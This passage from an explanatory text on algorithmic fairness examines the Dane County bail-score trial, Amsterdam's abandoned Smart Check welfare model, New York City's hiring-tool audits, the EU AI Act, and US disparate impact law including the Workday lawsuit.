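*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score's recommendation alone, using a slightly updated version of the same data. A decision counted as an error if the judge released someone who then missed court or committed a crime, or required bail from someone who would have done neither.

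The second kind of error cannot be observed, but random assignment lets us measure the *change* in it. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each half of a trial. Without the score, the judge releases 700, and 100 of them offend. With it, the judge releases 720, and 90 offend. Mistaken releases fall by 10. The judge releases 600 harmless defendants without the score and 630 with it. Because assignment was random, each half contains about the same number of harmless defendants, H. The number who needlessly had to pay bail is H − 600 without the score and H − 630 with it, so it falls by 30 whatever H is, and total errors fall by 40.

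In the real data, the score did not significantly change the judge's error rate, either overall or for white, non-white, male or female defendants. Seeing the recommendation reduced the share of cases in which the judge disagreed with it from 30% to 25%.

The judge decided every case in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate the best and worst results that the recommendation alone might have had. The recommendation would have required cash bail in over a third of cases, while the judge required it in a quarter. Even on the most favourable assumptions, it would have imposed bail needlessly much more often than the judge did. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but it dates from 2024 or earlier, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

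Giving the Dane County judge the score therefore produced no detectable benefit or racial harm. In the Colorado child-protection trial, by contrast, workers seemed to make better choices with a score. The judge may have gained less because much of the relevant information was easy to get elsewhere.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check, which would eventually replace the caseworker's first look. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

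Amsterdam had reason to be careful with its welfare fraud algorithm. A Dutch government algorithm had helped produce a scandal in which nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud, and the cabinet resigned in 2021. Amsterdam consulted outside experts, chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, and gave journalists several versions of it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the journalists' tests.

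The model used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Over half of these were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The labels depended partly on investigators' subjective judgement.

The journalists' results for the original model show how much depended on the choice of fairness test.

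| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appears biased against non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and against Dutch applicants in the last. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

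To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 50 of them worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them worth investigating. If each of those 50 Western cases counts as 1.1 cases and each of those 60 non-Western cases as 0.92, both groups have about 55 cases worth investigating. The developer then adjusts the weights of the other cases in the opposite direction so that each group still totals 100. After the city's actual reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

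Some critics doubted that better numbers would settle the matter. In March 2022, the Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates, had already told the city to stop the experiment. It argued that the experiment affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate given that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results by nationality could hide unequal treatment of groups such as migrant women.

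The city went ahead with a pilot on real applications in 2023. It promised, in its entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, to determine afterwards whether the new way of working was better for Amsterdam's citizens. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It sent more people to investigators than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. It was also biased again, this time in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones and women 22% more often than men. The journalists found that it also wrongly flagged parents more often, which the city had not checked.

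Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the extra investigations. The reversal is harder to explain. Different people may have applied during the pilot, or the correction may have fitted patterns that existed only in the earlier data. Chance could also have contributed. For example, if equal numbers of women and men applied and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, a 22% difference would mean about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. A model equally likely to wrongly flag women and men would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five.

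Staff wanted another year to improve the model, but the project manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not say for certain that it was not discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

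The city then went back to caseworkers, though its own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calls this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with biases of its own. Stopping was still reasonable regardless of fairness, because the model had neither reduced investigations nor found more errors. But the city could not tell which process was fairer to applicants. The journalists' two accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. The city could have compared the two processes by randomly assigning half the applications to each and having investigators check a sample of the unflagged applications in both groups.

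### When trials fall short

Trials are slow. In Dane County, researchers planned 30 months of assignment and two years of follow-up, and the analysis published in 2024 still used interim data. By the time final results are available, a court may have different judges or have changed the score it uses.

Trials also need many more cases to measure a change in a gap than an average effect. Reducing the margin of error for the racial gap among men from 9 points to 3 would take nine times as many men, or over 13,000. Dane County would need about nine years to process that many at the rate of the trial's first year.

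One case can also affect another. A judge who sees scores in half of all cases may start to think differently about the rest, which would make the score's effect look smaller than it is. Imai and colleagues found no sign that scores shown on one hearing date affected decisions on the next, but their test could reliably detect only large effects, such as one that nearly tripled the odds of a harsher decision. Cases can also compete for staff time as a system grows. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe a digital health service that did well in a pilot but not in a larger trial, because its few staff could not respond to so many patients in time.

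Randomising who gets a score raises fewer ethical problems than randomising detention, because a defendant whose judge has no score gets the hearing they would have had without the trial. Amsterdam's critics objected even to testing a score on people who depended on welfare. Researchers can reduce the risk with rules for stopping a trial early, but they can't use a trial to answer an objection to profiling itself.

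Results from one court may not transfer to other places, because another county will have different judges, laws and defendants. They may not even hold in the same court after the study ends, since people who know that researchers are watching may pay more attention to a tool.

Quasi-experiments, which use differences that researchers did not assign, can cover more people and more years than trials. Examples include the before-and-after comparison in Allegheny County and the comparisons of people just above and just below a cut-off in Kentucky and Virginia. Comparisons near a cut-off give convincing results for people close to it but little evidence about anyone else. Researchers can also combine a small trial with a large set of ordinary records, using the trial to check whether estimates from the records are biased.

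Researchers can use simulations to study decision rules that no institution has tried. Imai and colleagues estimated from the Dane County data that a signature bond would be best for the vast majority of defendants unless a new offence counted as much worse than a needlessly harsh decision. This suggests that the score's recommendations may be too severe, but the estimate depends on the same doubtful assumption about hidden information. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* describes a 2018 simulation in which judges with risk scores produced smaller racial disparities than judges alone. Disparities would shrink this way only if judges acted on the scores, and in Dane County the score hardly changed the judge's decisions.

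## What laws and audits examine

Few laws require an organisation to measure a system's effects as the Dane County researchers did. Most cover only some parts of the pipeline. New York City regulates what hiring tools recommend, the European Union regulates training data and human supervision, and American disparate impact law covers how an employer's practices affect different groups.

### New York City's hiring audits

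New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias every year, and the employer or agency must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to the trade site CIO Dive.

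The auditor mainly calculates the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The adverse impact ratio at Upstart also compares groups' selection rates.

Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs at a company that uses such a tool.

| | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
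| The tool selects | 400 (40%) | 360 (36%) | 0.90 |
| The company hires | 100 (10%) | 54 (5.4%) | 0.54 |

The company would publish the 0.90. The calculation stops at the step where the company uses the tool, so it leaves out what interviewers do afterwards.

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a disparity even in the tool's own scores. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, for a ratio of 1. If the top 200 scores belong to 140 men and 60 women, and the company interviews only those 200, the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

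The law sets no minimum ratio, so a company can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, though a plaintiff might later use the figure in court. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other evidence. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided it did not apply to them.

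The city has done little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

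### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more of the pipeline. It treats many systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits and law enforcement as high-risk. Three of its articles matter most for fairness.

| Article | Who must act | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data governance | The provider, usually the developer | How the provider chose, labelled and checked its data, including for bias |
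| 14, human oversight | The provider | Whether a person can understand, override and stop the system |
| 27, fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring and some insurance systems | How the organisation will use the system, whom it could harm, who will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong |

Article 10 requires providers to set out their assumptions about what the data measure. If it had applied to the hospital score, the developer would have had to explain why the score used cost to find patients who needed care, and a reviewer could have objected. The article also singles out bias in systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as police patrols influence crime records. But it doesn't specify a fairness criterion, and a provider can document an assumption without testing it.

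The impact assessment in Article 27 comes closest to covering the whole pipeline, because it deals with the organisation's own procedures and staff, but most private employers don't have to carry one out. Organisations complete it before they first use the system, so it is a forecast. They don't have to compare the system with their existing process or measure its results. Amsterdam prepared for Smart Check with much of the care that Article 27 calls for, but discovered only in the pilot that the model's bias had reversed.

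None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without meeting these duties. It isn't clear whether retraining a predictor on new data would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

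The same regulation added Article 4a, which it did not postpone. This article allows organisations that use AI systems, as well as those that develop them, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One reason the European Union gives for including these users is that their actions can also cause bias. But Article 4a doesn't require them to look for bias, and it forbids them to share the sensitive data with other parties, which will make it harder for outside researchers to check their results.

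### Does a human overseer correct bias?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is based on the assumption that people who understand a system and can override it will reduce the risks of using it. European data protection law restricts decisions made solely by machines for a similar reason. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. A lender therefore can't avoid the restriction just by having an employee approve whatever the score implies.

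In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Green also thinks the policies do harm, because they make faulty algorithms seem safe to adopt and let agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line staff. Green instead proposes that an agency first be required to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the proposal.

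The field evidence suggests that Green is too pessimistic about people's ability to oversee algorithms but right about the policies that require them to. Allegheny County's screeners were less likely to follow scores that were wrong, while participants in a hiring experiment went along with biased advice. Because oversight works in some settings and fails in others, requiring it by law doesn't guarantee a benefit, and it is reasonable to ask an agency for evidence about its own staff and tool.

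Article 14 also doesn't mention selective overriding, such as when a judge follows lenient advice for white defendants but rejects it for black defendants. It requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, but this judge isn't trusting the machine too much and may understand it perfectly well.

Oversight may still be worth having where it doesn't improve decisions. If an official has to sign each refusal of a benefit, the applicant can question someone who is able to explain the decision and reverse it. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe several roles for a human overseer besides correcting errors, including taking responsibility and protecting the dignity of the person affected.

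This is a good defence when the official has real power. But an official who has to check 240 applications in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. The official can take the blame for a mistake but has little chance of preventing it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". An agency that defends oversight on grounds of accountability should therefore be able to show that overseers have time to read the files and sometimes overrule the system, and that people who appeal can get a decision changed.

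### Disparate impact law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the law also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The company required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded black workers disproportionately. Under this doctrine, an employer can be liable for a practice because of its effects, whether they come from a formula, a manager or both.

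A case has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out:

1. The worker or applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker or applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

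The search for less discriminatory models at Upstart followed the last of these steps. Black and colleagues argue that the doctrine will be weak in practice unless people have better tools for finding the source of a disparity.

Plaintiffs usually have to identify which practice caused the harm. But if they show that the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the statute lets a court treat the whole process as one practice. A rejected applicant could then challenge a score and the recruiters' use of it together.

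An employer also can't excuse an unfair step by pointing to a fair overall result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of all black candidates and 14% of all white candidates. The Supreme Court still allowed black candidates who had failed the test to sue, because promoting other black candidates did not help them.

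### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, which include many police forces and courts. The Education Department did the same for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

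The most detailed argument for the retreat is a June 2026 opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. The Office points out that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another. Employers who fear lawsuits may therefore make decisions based on race to even out results between groups, as New Haven did when it discarded a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better. The Office concludes that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional, and it would limit liability to practices that suggest intentional discrimination.

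On this reading, an employer only has to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Almost any tool that predicts something about job performance would qualify. Plaintiffs would also have to prove that the challenged practice, not another of the employer's practices, caused the disparity. In the hiring example with ratios of 0.90 and 0.54, they would have to separate the tool's contribution from the interviewers', using records that only the company has.

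The opinion also creates a problem for employers who want a less discriminatory model. The Office of Legal Counsel keeps the step in which a plaintiff proposes an equally effective alternative, but it considers a race-neutral action intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. An employer who chose between two equally accurate models by comparing their effects on black and white applicants could be accused of intentional discrimination.

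The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, and it leaves private and state claims in place, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to withdraw its 1978 hiring guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, to the White House for review.

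The federal retreat from disparate impact enforcement matters more for courts and police forces than for employers. Workers can still sue under Title VII without the EEOC's support. But the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce the disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. A defendant who objects to the effects of a court's risk score therefore can't sue under those rules, which the Justice Department has stopped enforcing.

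Some states have moved in the opposite direction. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. California rules adopted in 2025 require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important private case is against Workday, which sells software that many large employers use to screen applicants. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued the company, alleging that its tools had discriminated against him and others. Workday replied that it was not the applicants' employer. According to the law firm Maynard Nexsen, the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software.

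In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to bring their age claims together, even though they had applied for different jobs at companies that may have used the software differently (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Workday has since argued that federal age discrimination law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims, a position two federal appeals courts have taken in other cases, according to HR Dive.

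In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, including those of people outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people by using signs such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

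Workday's defence depends on the difference between automating a decision and assisting the person who makes it. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones. If a company interviews exactly the people the tool recommends, older applicants are 80% as likely as younger ones to get an interview. If a company ignores the tool and interviews half of each group, their chances are equal. To find out how much harm a vendor's software did, the court would need to know how each client used it.

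### Narrow and wide audits

An audit of the tool alone is cheap because it needs only a table of selections or scores by group, and another auditor can repeat it the next year and compare the results. It also identifies who has to act, because a vendor can't blame a client's interviewers for what its own software recommended. One vendor's mistake can affect applicants at hundreds of companies, so it makes sense to check the software before anyone uses it. A better audit of the tool alone could fix some of the weaknesses of Local Law 144, for example by testing scores at the cut-offs employers use.

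A wider audit would follow cases from the prediction to the outcome, as Liu, Raji and colleagues recommend for evaluating these systems. It would need several kinds of record:

- **The advice and the final decision in each case.** The log should include whether the decision-maker saw the advice before deciding. In the hiring example, it would show that the ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.54 after the tool had made its selections.
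- **A baseline.** Suppose the company hired 100 men and 40 women from a similar pool in the year before it bought the tool, a ratio of 0.40. The new ratio of 0.54 is still low, but women's chances improved after the company adopted the tool. Without the baseline, an auditor might recommend scrapping it.
- **Outcomes.** Job performance could show whether the company was hiring the right people, though only for those it hired. Local results matter because a vendor's own tests may not transfer. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of a widely used hospital model, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis while issuing alerts for 18% of all patients.
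- **Group membership.** An auditor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them.

Current law requires only some of these records. When the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, users of a system will have to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short to link a bail recommendation to what a defendant does over two years, and the logs may not include the judge's final decision. In the United States, some data on group membership may disappear. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted in July to propose ending a requirement, in place since 1966, that companies with at least 100 employees report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers in ten broad job categories. These reports don't cover rejected applicants, so they can't replace a log of decisions, but they give outsiders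 a rough check on whom companies employ.

Wider audits also need enough cases. A company that hires ten people a year can learn almost nothing from its own hiring ratio. A vendor could combine the records of many such companies, but only if they told it whom they had hired. Employers that use Barcelona's public employment agency do not share this information.
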